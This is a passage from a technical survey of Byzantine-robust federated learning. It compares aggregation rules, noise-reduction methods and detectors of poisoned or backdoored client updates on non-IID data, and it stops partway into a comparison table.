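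In the five-client example from the first section, the honest clients sent +4.25, +1, −0.25 and −1, and the attacker sent +42. With $v = 0$ and $\tau = 3$, both +4.25 and +42 become +3. The average is then 1.15, close to the honest average of 1. If honest client C, at −4, replaces the attacker, the result is −0.05 and the true average is 0. The rule keeps every client, which probably helps it with non-IID data. But the right $\tau$ depends on how much honest updates vary, and the proof covers at most 10% Byzantine clients.

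### Larger minibatches and momentum

Noise within clients can hide an attack even when all clients hold the same kind of data. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 50% when 20% of the clients shifted their updates slightly, staying within the spread of honest updates.

The simplest remedy is a larger minibatch. Karimireddy and colleagues tested median-based rules with 16 honest clients, IID data and just one example per gradient. Each digit was half as common as the one before. The rules reached only 75% accuracy, which is the share of the data belonging to the two most common digits. Each gradient carried information about a single digit, usually one of those two, so the medians followed the gradients from those two digits.

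Skewed noise causes a similar error. For a distribution with density $3x^{-4}$ above 1, the mean is 1.5 but the median is 1.26, and adding clients doesn't close the gap. Larger minibatches narrow it because averages of many examples are less skewed. They reduce minibatch noise and, if each example gets its own dropout mask, dropout noise too. The client has to compute more but needs no history from earlier rounds, so the method suits phones that take part only once. It can't help much if the phone holds only a few examples.

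Clients that take part in every round can average over time instead. With worker momentum, each client sends a running average of its gradients:

$$m_{i,t} = \beta\,m_{i,t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t}.$$

This roughly averages the last $1/(1-\beta)$ gradients, or 10 at $\beta = 0.9$ and 100 at $\beta = 0.99$. If the model barely changes, the noise variance falls to $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ of its original value. At $\beta = 0.99$ that is 1/199, so the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of 14. The bias that 20% of clients can cause in a median shrinks by the same factor, from 0.32 to 0.023 of the original standard deviation.

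Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that some use of history is necessary. If a rule treats each round's updates as an anonymous set, there are problems with IID data on which its error stays at the order of $\delta\sigma^2$ or above, where $\delta$ is the Byzantine share, however long training runs. The server can avoid this bound, though not the $\delta\zeta^2$ bound for non-IID data, by tracking clients over time, but only if the same clients are malicious throughout. If the set of malicious clients could change every round, the bound would apply to every algorithm, so the server needs some form of registration to stop attackers from returning under new identities.

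*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* reports the largest set of experiments on momentum, with 7,560 training runs. In the main comparison, five of 15 clients on MNIST and five of 25 on CIFAR-10 were malicious and used one of four attacks. With momentum at $\beta = 0.99$, the aggregation rules that met the paper's robustness criterion reached about the same accuracy as training without attackers. Without momentum, some attacks seriously reduced the accuracy of the same rules.

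Momentum did not help every rule. One rule that failed the criterion did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum. Centred clipping resisted one attack much better at $\beta = 0.99$ but did far worse against flipped labels, although it performed well at $\beta = 0.9$. More momentum brings honest clients' updates closer together but moves them away from the current gradient, because they average in older gradients. At $\beta = 0.99$, the average age of the gradients included is 99 rounds.

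All of these runs used IID data. Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum on non-IID digits and found that it was not enough on its own to defend against attacks that exploit honest variation. Averaging over time does not remove a client's lasting difference from the others.

Momentum also doesn't make a client's update more reliable if the client participates in only one round. If its running average starts at zero, the client sends $(1-\beta)g$, where $g$ is its gradient. At $\beta = 0.99$, this is a hundredth of the gradient, but the noise shrinks by the same factor as the signal.

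### Correcting each gradient

Momentum reduces noise by using old gradients, which may be out of date. Byrd-SAGA, the method that Wu and colleagues proposed, uses old gradients only to estimate how unusual the current example is. Each client stores the latest gradient it computed for every one of its $N$ examples. When it draws example $j$, it sends

$$g_i = \nabla\ell_j(w) - \nabla\ell_j(w_j^{\text{old}}) + \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\nabla\ell_k(w_k^{\text{old}}),$$

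where $w_k^{\text{old}}$ is the model at the time of example $k$'s stored gradient. The server then takes the geometric median of the clients' messages.

Suppose client A from the first section holds the examples 12, 14, 16 and 18. When the weight was 10, it stored their gradients of −2, −4, −6 and −8, which have a mean of −5. The weight has since moved to 11, where the mean gradient is −4. If A draws 18, the ordinary gradient is −7, but the corrected one is −7 + 8 − 5 = −4. If it draws 12, the corrected gradient is −1 + 2 − 5 = −4. The correction is exact here because the gradient changes by the same amount for every example, but in a neural network it removes only part of the noise.

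For strongly convex problems, Wu and colleagues bound the squared distance between the final weights and the best ones by

$$\frac{4C^2}{\mu^2}(\sigma^2+\zeta^2)\ \text{ for ordinary SGD},\qquad \frac{10C^2}{\mu^2}\,\zeta^2\ \text{ for Byrd-SAGA},$$

where $\mu$ measures the curvature and $C$ is the factor from their bound on the geometric median. Within-client noise has disappeared from the second bound, but the constant is larger, so it is tighter only if $\sigma^2$ exceeds $1.5\,\zeta^2$. With strongly non-IID data, the theory may therefore promise no improvement.

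The experiments tested the method on MNIST with 50 honest clients and 20 malicious ones, using a network with one hidden layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 15,000 steps, with the geometric median as the aggregation rule in every case.

| Attack | SGD, one example | SGD, minibatch of 50 | Byrd-SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| Random noise | 92.5 | 98.0 | 96.4 |
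| Reversed gradients | 0.03 | 90.3 | 86.4 |
| Messages that cancel the honest ones | 26.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |

Both ways of reducing noise made training far more robust. Minibatches of 50 did better than Byrd-SAGA in three of the four comparisons, but required 50 new gradients per step instead of one. On another dataset, the variance of honest messages was around 0.1 for single examples, 0.01 for minibatches of 50 and 0.001 for Byrd-SAGA. The experimenters divided the data evenly among clients, so these results provide little evidence about non-IID data.

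The stored gradients take up a lot of memory. In the MNIST test, each client had 1,200 images and the network had about 40,000 weights, so the gradients come to about 190 megabytes per client, compared with 0.16 megabytes for the model. The client also has to compute a gradient for every example before training starts, which is not worthwhile for a phone that may join only once.

The analysis of Byrd-SAGA assumes that each example has one fixed gradient at any given weights, and dropout breaks this assumption. The client computes the stored gradient under one mask and the new gradient under another, so their difference contains noise from both. In the one-unit network from the second section, the gradient under dropout was 0 or −2, with a variance of 1. If a client's data consists of many copies of that example, there is no minibatch noise to remove, but the correction raises the dropout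 variance from 1 to about 2.

### Variance reduction up to 2026

Newer methods avoid the table of stored gradients. Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*, have each client keep two running averages:

$$v_t = \nabla\ell(w_t; b_t) + \beta\big(v_{t-1} - \nabla\ell(w_{t-1}; b_t)\big), \qquad u_t = \beta\,u_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,v_t.$$

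The client computes the gradient on the current minibatch $b_t$ at both the new and the previous weights. It uses the difference to correct its old average for the change in the model, then averages the result again. In a simpler version without the correction, when $\beta$ is close to 1, the second average leaves about half the noise variance that ordinary momentum does. To save bandwidth, the client sends only the largest changes since its last report.

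The correction requires one extra gradient per minibatch but makes training faster in theory. When the number of rounds is large, making the gradient ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as many rounds with the correction and 10,000 times as many without it. This applies only while the gradient is well above the remaining error caused by data differences.

Unlike the table in Byrd-SAGA, this correction can also cancel dropout noise, because the client computes both gradients in the same round and can use the same dropout masks for both. The client's software would have to be set up to reuse the masks, since dropout normally draws new ones on every pass.

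Li and colleagues compared the methods on a binary classification task with non-IID data and 20 clients, eight of them malicious. Both of their versions converged quickly under four attacks and resisted them better than three earlier methods did. The corrected version kept the variance of honest messages low throughout. An earlier method that occasionally computes gradients over all of a client's data also converged quickly, but its loss fluctuated a lot under attack.

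Faster noise reduction has not removed the error from non-IID data. The error bound for both new methods includes a term of $32\kappa\zeta^2$, where $\kappa$ is smaller for better aggregation rules. Li and colleagues list five earlier methods, published between 2021 and 2026, and the remaining error of each also grows with $\zeta^2$, as the lower bound in the third section requires.

The new methods also require every client to report in every round and the server to store each client's last estimate, so they suit a few hospitals better than millions of phones. The partial-participation method in Malinovskii's 2026 thesis adapts an earlier variance-reduction method from the same line of work.

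### Mixing clients before aggregation

Bucketing reduces differences between client updates by averaging them in groups. In each round, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket, and applies a robust rule to the bucket averages.

In the third section's example, 51 clients sent +1 and 50 sent −1, so the median was 1 although the mean was 0.01. If the server pairs these clients at random and averages each pair, about half of the pairs contain one of each and average to 0. Roughly a quarter average to +1 and a quarter to −1, so the median of the pair averages is 0.

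Karimireddy and colleagues proved that buckets of $s$ honest clients have a variance $s$ times smaller than single clients, counting both noise and data differences. But one malicious client spoils its whole bucket, so the malicious share can grow by up to a factor of $s$. For example, pairing 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, gives 12 pairs and one client left over. At most 5 of these 13 buckets contain an attacker, and the average is about 4.6, which raises the malicious share from 20% to about 35%.

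The next table shows the accuracy on non-IID digits with and without pairing, for the same two experiments as in the first table.

| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, paired | Copying | Copying, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

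With pairing, the geometric median performed nearly as well as plain averaging, but Krum still performed poorly under copying. That fits the theorem, whose guarantee for Krum with bucketing holds only while fewer than a quarter of the buckets are malicious, compared with half for the two medians. In further tests with five kinds of attack, bucketing improved almost every rule. Larger buckets made training faster, but pairs were often good enough.

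Bucketing can't reduce error below the lower bound either. The lowest possible squared error is proportional to the malicious share times the honest variance. Bucketing multiplies the share by up to $s$ and divides the variance by $s$, so the product stays about the same. It helps by improving aggregation rules whose error was further above the bound than necessary.

Bucketing requires no extra work from the clients and works just as well if each client takes part only once. However, the server can't tell which client is responsible for a suspicious bucket, so it would also have to examine the updates individually to exclude attackers.

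### Splitting updates into parts

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting*, traced the failure of robust rules on non-IID data to two opposite problems. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the clients malicious, rules designed to include all honest clients, such as MultiKrum, let in many more malicious updates when the data were non-IID. The median and other rules that used fewer updates kept the attackers out but also excluded honest clients whose data were needed.

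The first problem gets worse as models grow. If honest updates have a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, their typical distance from the mean is the square root of the number of coordinates. For the digit network with 79,510 weights, this is 282, so a rule based only on total distance tolerates changes far larger than the normal spread in any one coordinate. In a group of 80 coordinates, the typical distance is only about 9.

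Gradient splitting therefore divides the coordinates at random into $p$ groups and applies a robust rule to each group to get a reference $r^{(q)}$. It does not use these references as the new update, because they may still ignore clients with unusual data. Instead, it adds up each client's distances from them,

$$S_i = \sum_{q=1}^{p}\big\lVert u_i^{(q)} - r^{(q)}\big\rVert,$$

and averages the complete updates of the $n-f$ clients with the lowest scores. The error bound contains the factor $1 + (n-f+1)/p$. With 40 honest clients, this is 42 for a single group and 2 for 41 groups, and further splitting can at most halve it again.

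The method tries to choose better among differing updates without reducing either kind of honest variation, and both $\sigma^2$ and the data differences remain in the bound. Clients don't have to do anything extra or take part regularly. Liu and colleagues report better results than existing defences on four datasets. But the server always removes $f$ clients, even in a round without attackers.

### Correcting local training

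Bucketing mixes differences between clients after they have arisen. Clients can also correct for them during local training, where they grow with every step. Each client keeps an estimate $h_i$ of its own gradient, and the server sends everyone an estimate $h$ of the common gradient. The client then trains with

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\big(\nabla F_i(w) - h_i + h\big).$$

The three clients in the first section's toy round have data with means of 15, 9 and 2. At the shared weight of 10, their gradients are −5, +1 and +8, and the weighted average is 0. With the correction, client A's gradient at any weight is $(w-15) + 5 + 0 = w - 10$. B and C get the same result. All three stay at 10 and send updates of zero, whereas without the correction their updates ranged from −4 to +4.25. In a neural network, the clients' gradients change differently as the weights move, so their updates would still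 differ somewhat.

But the common estimate has to come from the clients. If C falsely reports a gradient of 58 instead of 8, the average rises to 10 and the corrected gradient for A and B becomes $w$. Both now move towards 0, the wrong answer, and a server that looks for disagreement between their updates would find none. The server could combine the reported gradients with a robust rule, but these gradients differ as much as the clients' data do, so the same limit applies at this earlier step.

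Malinovskii's thesis proves that local steps can reduce the number of communication rounds, and that a variance-reduced version removes the error that noisy local steps usually leave. It studies Byzantine clients separately, so the speed-up is not evidence of robustness. Variance reduction also needs up-to-date estimates, but a client returning after a long absence has an old one, and a new client must compute one before it can start.

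### Noise that clients add for privacy

Differential privacy works against all of these efforts, because the noise that clients add for it can push the variance-to-norm ratio beyond what robust rules allow. For minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), the noise formula of Guerraoui and colleagues and the rule's limit of $(n-f)/(2f)$, both from the second section, together require a minibatch of at least

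$$b \ge \frac{4f\sqrt{2D\ln(1.25/\delta_{\text{priv}})}}{\varepsilon(n-f)}$$

for a model with $D$ weights, even if all other variation vanished and the true gradient had the largest permitted length. Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta_{\text{priv}}$ set the strength of the privacy protection. The table applies the formula to the digit network with 79,510 weights, 20 clients, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta_{\text{priv}} = 10^{-5}$.

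| Byzantine clients | Smallest minibatch, longest gradient | Smallest minibatch, gradient a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 576 | 5,753 |
| 5 | 3,643 | 36,430 |

A client with 500 images could not meet any of these conditions. The required minibatch size grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with 100 times as many weights needs a minibatch ten times as large.

The guarantee in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* does not depend on the variance-to-norm ratio, so with IID data, privacy noise slows training but does not invalidate the proof. The error bound is proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds, so the number of rounds needed to reach a given error is proportional to the variance. At a minibatch size of 256, the privacy noise in this example is 21 times as long as the largest permitted gradient. If ordinary noise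 were as long as that gradient, adding the privacy noise would multiply both the variance and the number of rounds by more than 450.

Training that long would weaken privacy, since every round reveals a little more about the same data. Under standard privacy accounting, the standard deviation of the noise in each round must grow roughly as $\sqrt T$ to keep the total protection fixed over $T$ rounds. The variance then grows roughly as $T$, which cancels the benefit of averaging over $T$ rounds. Momentum is therefore much more effective at averaging out accidental noise from minibatches and dropout masks than noise added to protect the clients' data.

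## Tests of detectors on non-IID data

A detector has to distinguish attackers from the honest variation that remains after noise reduction and mixing. Many tests don't measure this directly. They report the shared model's final accuracy, or the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs carrying the attacker's trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Both figures can look good even when the server misses an attacker that did little damage or removes honest clients whose data others also hold. True- and false-positive rates measure detection directly, as the shares of attackers and of honest clients that the server flags. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for seven detectors at three levels of label skew.

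### Size and direction of updates

One experiment tested whether a malicious client's updates are unusually large. It split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with a Dirichlet α of 0.3 and drew ten clients per round, and one malicious client planted a backdoor. Averaged over rounds, that client's gradient norm (the length of its update) was slightly below that of most honest clients. Its last-layer weights moved a moderate distance in an unremarkable direction. The honest clients with long and variable updates were the ones most often mistaken for attackers.

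Some honest clients in this test held both a lot of data and a very uneven label mix. Each client made two passes over its data, so one with three times as many examples took three times as many steps, and its update may have been longer for that reason alone. The measurement doesn't separate this effect from the effect of an uneven label mix. The test also had only one attacker, so it can't show where malicious clients usually fall.

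The detection rates follow a similar pattern. Each cell in the table gives the true-positive rate and then the false-positive rate, in per cent, for MultiKrum or FLAME. FLAME, a 2022 system, clusters updates by direction, removes outliers, then clips the rest and adds noise. One of the ten clients in each attacked round was malicious. CIFAR-100 has photographs in 100 classes, and EMNIST has handwritten characters.

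| Dataset and detector | α = 0.9 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MultiKrum | 93.5 / 34.1 | 62.0 / 37.6 | 57.5 / 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10, FLAME | 99.0 / 33.4 | 69.0 / 36.8 | 62.0 / 37.5 |
| CIFAR-100, MultiKrum | 98.0 / 22.4 | 96.0 / 22.7 | 2.0 / 33.1 |
| CIFAR-100, FLAME | 97.0 / 22.6 | 95.0 / 22.8 | 5.0 / 32.8 |
| EMNIST, MultiKrum | 100.0 / 22.2 | 98.0 / 22.4 | 9.0 / 32.3 |
| EMNIST, FLAME | 100.0 / 22.0 | 97.0 / 22.3 | 9.0 / 32.1 |

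MultiKrum's false-positive rates mostly reflect how many clients it removes. Its rates on CIFAR-100 and EMNIST are consistent with removing three clients per round. The false-positive rate is then 22.2% (two of the nine honest clients) if the attacker is among the three removed, and 33.3% (three of nine) if it isn't.

At α = 0.3, MultiKrum caught the attacker 9% of the time on EMNIST and 2% on CIFAR-100, while removing three clients at random would catch it 30% of the time. The malicious update must therefore usually have been closer to the middle of the group than the honest updates that MultiKrum discarded. On CIFAR-100, the detection rate fell from 96% at α = 0.6 to 2% at α = 0.3, so a good result under mild skew is weak evidence of how a detector will perform under stronger skew. These comparisons include no IID case.

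Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, have the server learn what honest updates look like before any attack begins. In each of the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, the server takes the last-layer gradient from every client, computes the cosine similarities between them and splits the clients into two clusters. It treats the larger, denser cluster as honest and records the mean and standard deviation of its similarity scores. At the end of these "safe rounds", it averages the recorded values to get the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ of a normal distribution. From then on it accepts client $i$, with similarity score $s_i$, only if

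$$\frac{|s_i - \mu|}{\sigma_s} \le z,$$

where $z$ is a fixed cutoff.

The method assumes that no attacker takes part in the safe rounds, so every client in the smaller cluster is honest, yet the server leaves that cluster out of its baseline. Suppose honest scores follow a normal distribution and the smaller cluster holds the lowest fifth of them. The remaining scores have a higher mean than the full set and 76% of its standard deviation. A cutoff of $z = 2$, which should reject about 5% of honest clients, would reject about 15%, mostly those with unusually low similarity to the rest.

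A fixed baseline also goes out of date. If clients send single gradients, the typical cosine similarity between two honest ones is roughly

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla F\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla F\rVert^2 + \zeta^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

With the second section's invented figures, where the total variance is 2.5, this similarity falls from 0.62 to 0.09 as the common gradient shrinks from length 2 to 0.5. Minibatch and dropout noise also lower the similarity by adding to $\sigma^2$, so an honest client with ordinary data could fail the test because it uses smaller minibatches or heavier dropout than the others.

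Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested GShield with 50 clients, half of them active in each round, at α = 0.5. Between 5% and 25% of the clients flipped labels. They measured recall rather than detection rates. Recall here is the share of test examples from the class the attackers relabelled that the shared model still classifies correctly. On CIC-Darknet2020, which contains network-traffic records, with 25% of clients malicious and five safe rounds, recall was 77% with GShield and below 1% with Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and FLAME. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images, with 5% of clients malicious, recall was 95.9% with GShield and 95.6% with FLAME.

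Recall in these tests seems to depend on more than the attack. On CIC-Darknet2020 with five safe rounds, recall under the trimmed mean rose from 15% to 76% when the share of malicious clients went from 5% to 10%. More attackers shouldn't raise recall, so the 15% may come from random variation between runs or from which clients held the class. The paper's headline gain of 43 to 65 percentage points matches the 5% case, where all four older methods did unusually badly.

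GShield also did best when clients added noise for differential privacy. That test changes the noise without changing the data, but it is weak evidence of how GShield handles minibatch or dropout noise, which differs in size and distribution. The experiments kept α at 0.5, so they can't show how much worse GShield performs on non-IID data than on IID data.

### Behaviour of the submitted model

The server can also run each client's model and examine its response, instead of measuring the update's length or direction. *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) does this without real data. In each round, the server feeds 100 random-noise inputs to the current shared model and to every client's model. It averages each model's activations, the outputs of its internal units, over the 100 inputs. It then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it,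 on the shared model's activations. A client gets a high score if the autoencoder reconstructs its activations badly. The server removes clients whose scores exceed the round's mean by more than $\lambda = 2$ standard deviations and averages the rest.

This assumes that an honest client's model responds to noise much as the shared model does. For a small update $\Delta$, Hallaji and colleagues approximate the squared change in average activations as

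$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\Delta,$$

where $J$ describes how the activations depend on the weights. The formula applies to honest and poisoned updates alike, so anything that changes the weights can raise the score, including minibatch noise, dropout noise and unusual data. The method can separate attackers only if poisoning moves the weights in directions that affect the activations more than honest training does. Using the same noise inputs for every model avoids adding a further source of differences between clients, but it doesn't remove the randomness already in their weights.

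Hallaji and colleagues support the threshold with Cantelli's inequality, which implies that at most $1/(1+\lambda^2)$ of any distribution can lie $\lambda$ or more standard deviations above its mean. Applied to the scores within one round, the inequality also limits how many clients the server can remove. At $\lambda = 2$, fewer than 20% of scores can exceed the threshold, so the server can remove at most nine of 50 clients. In the tests with the most attackers, ten of the 50 were malicious, so the server must have kept at least one of them in every round. At $\lambda = 3$, it could remove at most four clients.

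Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA on EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, with 2% to 20% of clients malicious. The attackers altered images, flipped labels or planted backdoors. FedNIA had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared. Hallaji and colleagues also plotted false-alarm and missed-detection rates for three values of $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ reduced false alarms but let more attackers through, and they chose 2 as a compromise. They kept one minibatch size per dataset and mention no dropout in their networks, so the results don't show which kind of variation in honest clients' updates caused the false alarms. They leave extreme data imbalance to future work.

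In a test without attackers on handwritten characters, the shared model learned more slowly at first under FedNIA than under plain averaging, then caught up. Hallaji and colleagues attribute the delay to the autoencoder, which needs time to train. If so, the server may have been removing useful honest updates while the autoencoder trained.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, combine weights and activations in a system called GeminiGuard. The server describes each client by its model's weights, the sum of its cosine similarities to the other models and the sum of its distances from them. It clusters the clients on these features and removes any client that is too far from every cluster's centre. It then feeds 50 trusted examples to each remaining model and records the activations in every layer except the last. For each client, it computes the average discrepancy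 $D_i$ between that client's activations and everyone else's, and weights the client's update by

$$\frac{\exp\!\big(1/(\tau D_i)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\!\big(1/(\tau D_k)\big)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ.

The clustering step gives some protection to honest clients with rare data. If several clients with similar rare data join the same round, they can form their own cluster and avoid being filtered out. But a lone client with the same data has no cluster nearby, and attackers with similar updates can also form a cluster. The activation step then gives a lower weight to any client that behaves differently from the majority, whether it is malicious or just unusual.

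Lyu and colleagues tested more types of difference between clients' data than most studies do. They used 100 clients, ten per round, with 20% malicious and half of each malicious client's data poisoned. The table gives the percentage success rates of a simple backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, so lower is better. FLDetector (2022) checks each client against its past updates, and FLTrust (2021) compares clients with an update that the server computes on clean data.

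| Defence | IID | Dirichlet, α = 0.3 | Two classes per client | Noisy images | Unequal amounts of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 5.3 | 14.7 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 25.7 |
| FLDetector | 2.5 | 16.4 | 17.4 | 9.3 | 36.3 |
| FLTrust | 8.9 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| GeminiGuard | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

All three older systems did worse on every non-IID split shown. Noisy images did relatively little harm. Unequal amounts of data did the most harm to FLAME and FLDetector, even though that split isn't designed to change the clients' label mixes. A detector that handles a Dirichlet label split may therefore still fail when some clients have far fewer examples. Lyu and colleagues kept the minibatch size at 64 throughout and did not vary dropout.

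The attack success rates reported for GeminiGuard are surprisingly low. Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 model trained on the Dirichlet split was 65.6% accurate. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign about 3.8% of images from other classes to the attacker's class by accident, but the reported success rate is 0.7%. On Sentiment-140, a set of tweets with only two labels, the unattacked model was wrong about a quarter of the time, yet attack success under GeminiGuard was around 1%. The model may seldom choose the attacker's class by mistake, or the measurement may leave out ordinary errors, although the paper's definition doesn't exclude them.

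The comparisons don't give true- or false-positive rates. With GeminiGuard, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three untargeted attacks stayed within about two points of the unattacked model's, which suggests that it doesn't discard much useful data overall. It could still be discarding updates from the few clients that hold a rare class.

### Consistency over time

FLDetector compares a client's update with its past updates, which should cancel any lasting offset, but it performed poorly in tests by Lyu and colleagues when clients had unequal amounts of data. Across five backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, attack success under FLDetector rose from 1–10% with IID data to 33–47% with unequal amounts. One possible cause is that clients with few examples train for fewer steps, so their updates have more noise relative to signal, but Lyu and colleagues didn't test this. They were also promoting a rival system,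 so their results are a useful but not neutral check on FLDetector.

Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022) address within-client noise in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*. Their method, MUD-HoG, keeps a short history for each client, which is the average of its last few updates, and a long history, which is the sum of all its past updates. The server first looks for clients whose short history points away from the median client's, a sign that they have reversed their gradients. It then clusters the others by distance to find clients that add random noise. The long history helps reveal targeted attacks because it shows the cumulative effect of a client's updates.

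Averaging helps against some attacks more than others. The table is based on the second section's figures, with data differences of 1 and noise of 1.5, and on a model that barely changes over ten rounds. Each attack adds 6 to a client's mean squared distance from the common gradient in any single round.

| Client | One round | Average of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.5 | 1.15 |
| Attacker with a steady bias | 8.5 | 7.15 |
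| Attacker that adds fresh noise | 8.5 | 1.75 |

The steady attacker rises from 3.4 times the honest figure to 6.2 times, while the noisy one falls to 1.5 times. Averaging hides the noisy attacker, but its noise also partly cancels over many rounds, so it does less harm.

Gupta and colleagues point out that honest clients with blurred or low-resolution images can look much like attackers that add noise. They call these honest clients unreliable. Their method, MUD-HoG, tries to separate them from the attackers at the largest gap in distance, assuming that attackers lie farther out. The server removes the attackers but keeps the unreliable clients at a reduced weight, since a cheap camera may have captured classes that no other client has. They acknowledge that the boundary between the two groups isn't clear-cut. They report that MUD-HoG withstood up to 47.5% malicious clients on non-IID data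 and lost about 1% in accuracy. The method assumes that attackers attack in every round.

A much cheaper signal is the training loss, the average error that each client reports with its update. Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, compute the relative change in client $i$'s loss $\ell_i$ since the previous round:

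$$\Delta_i^{(t)} = \frac{\big|\ell_i^{(t)} - \ell_i^{(t-1)}\big|}{\ell_i^{(t-1)} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The server flags a client if the change is above an upper threshold, or if it is below a lower threshold while the loss is still high. A flagged client keeps its place, but its updates count for less over the next few rounds.

Honest clients can trigger the upper threshold late in training, when losses are tiny. A rise from 0.02 to 0.04 is a relative change of about 100%, while a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 is only 25%. Dropout and small minibatches make the reported loss noisier, and a client that returns after many rounds may report a much lower loss because the shared model has improved. Clients also report their own losses, so a malicious client can falsify them. A malicious client that trains steadily on poisoned data may also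 show a smooth trend.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested a defence on MNIST for 20 rounds, using five clients with non-IID data, one of them malicious. Final accuracy was 0.84 with the defence and 0.41 without it. They describe the attack as the manipulation of reported losses, but Federated Averaging doesn't use those reports, so a false one can't lower accuracy by itself and something else must have caused the drop to 0.41. Final accuracy also doesn't measure how often the server flagged honest clients, and the test had no IID comparison.

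### A trusted reference

A server with clean data can compare clients' updates with a reference instead of with one another. In FLTrust, the server keeps a small clean "root" dataset and trains on it in each round, as a client would. It scores each client's update by how closely it matches the server's own update in direction, and an update at 90 degrees or more scores zero. The server then rescales the clients' updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by their scores. Unlike a rule based on majority behaviour, this can work when most clients are malicious.

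The reference update represents the clients only as well as the root dataset does. In the first section's toy federation, suppose the shared weight is 5 and the server's clean data have a mean of 10. The reference update is positive, and so are the updates from A and B, whose data have means of 15 and 9. C's data have a mean of 2, so its honest update is negative, opposite to the reference, and would remain so even if its minibatch noise were averaged away.

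Lyu and colleagues retested FLTrust and found only a modest loss on CIFAR-10, as the table above shows. On the tweets, however, the same simple backdoor's success rate rose from 3.3% with IID data to 46.7% with a Dirichlet split and 50.8% with the split that gives each client two classes. The tweet results need some caution because the tweets have only two labels, so the two-class split should be nearly the same as IID data unless Lyu and colleagues changed that setting.

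Many servers have no clean data, often for the same privacy reasons that led them to federated learning. In *FL-OA*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose outsourcing the check to another organisation that has a suitable root dataset. The server forwards each client's update to this auditor, which trains on the root dataset and compares the client's update with its own. The auditor compares only the model weights that seem most important, to avoid comparing millions of coordinates at once. It returns a score for each client, which the server uses to weight the clients' updates.

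FL-OA also tries to make honest updates more alike. At each local step, the client computes one gradient at its current weights and another after a small move uphill, which steers training towards flatter regions of the error surface. It mixes the two into $\tilde g$ and then moves by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\Big(\tilde g - h_k + \frac{w - W}{a}\Big),$$

where $W$ is the shared model, $h_k$ is a correction that client $k$ carries over from earlier rounds, and $a$ is a constant. The last term pulls the client back towards the shared model. After training, the client subtracts $(w - W)/a$ from $h_k$ and sends $w - W - a h_k$.

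In the toy federation, the gradients of A, B and C at the shared weight of 10 are −5, +1 and +8. If we ignore the uphill move and suppose each correction has settled at its client's own gradient, all three models stay at 10. The honest clients still send updates of $-a h_k$, which are +0.5, −0.1 and −0.8 at $a = 0.1$. These are much closer together than the uncorrected +4.25, −0.25 and −4, but the updates from A and C still point in opposite directions. A comparison based on size would therefore benefit more than one based on direction.

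The auditor runs the same training procedure as the clients. If it also uses the same dropout rate, it avoids much of the mismatch that arises when a server computes its reference with dropout off. Zhang and colleagues report that FL-OA outperformed existing defences under several data distributions. However, FL-OA requires an honest auditor. They also acknowledge that the root data in an earlier outsourced scheme differed from the clients' data, which pushed the reference away from honest updates. An auditor with unrepresentative data would cause the same problem in FL-OA.

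### A planted test

The server can also change the shared model before sending it out and check how each client's training affects the change. BackdoorIndicator, an earlier system, trains the shared model to give random labels to images unrelated to the task. Training in a backdoor tends to preserve those labels for the attacker's class, so the server flags clients whose models still give them. However, neural networks often classify unfamiliar images with high confidence, so honest clients' models can also score highly on this test.

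Coward relies on the opposite effect. Li and colleagues found that planting a second backdoor with a different target class tends to erase the first, and faster than ordinary training does. Their server therefore plants a harmless backdoor as a watermark. For a CIFAR-10 task, it takes 1,000 EMNIST images and briefly trains the model to give each character a fixed CIFAR-10 label. It also slightly warps a fifth of the images and trains the model to put all of those in class 8. After the clients have trained, the server flags any client whose model still puts fewer than 5% of the warped images in class 8.

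The next table shows both systems in the same tests as MultiKrum and FLAME, again with the true-positive rate followed by the false-positive rate.

| Dataset and detector | α = 0.9 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.3 |
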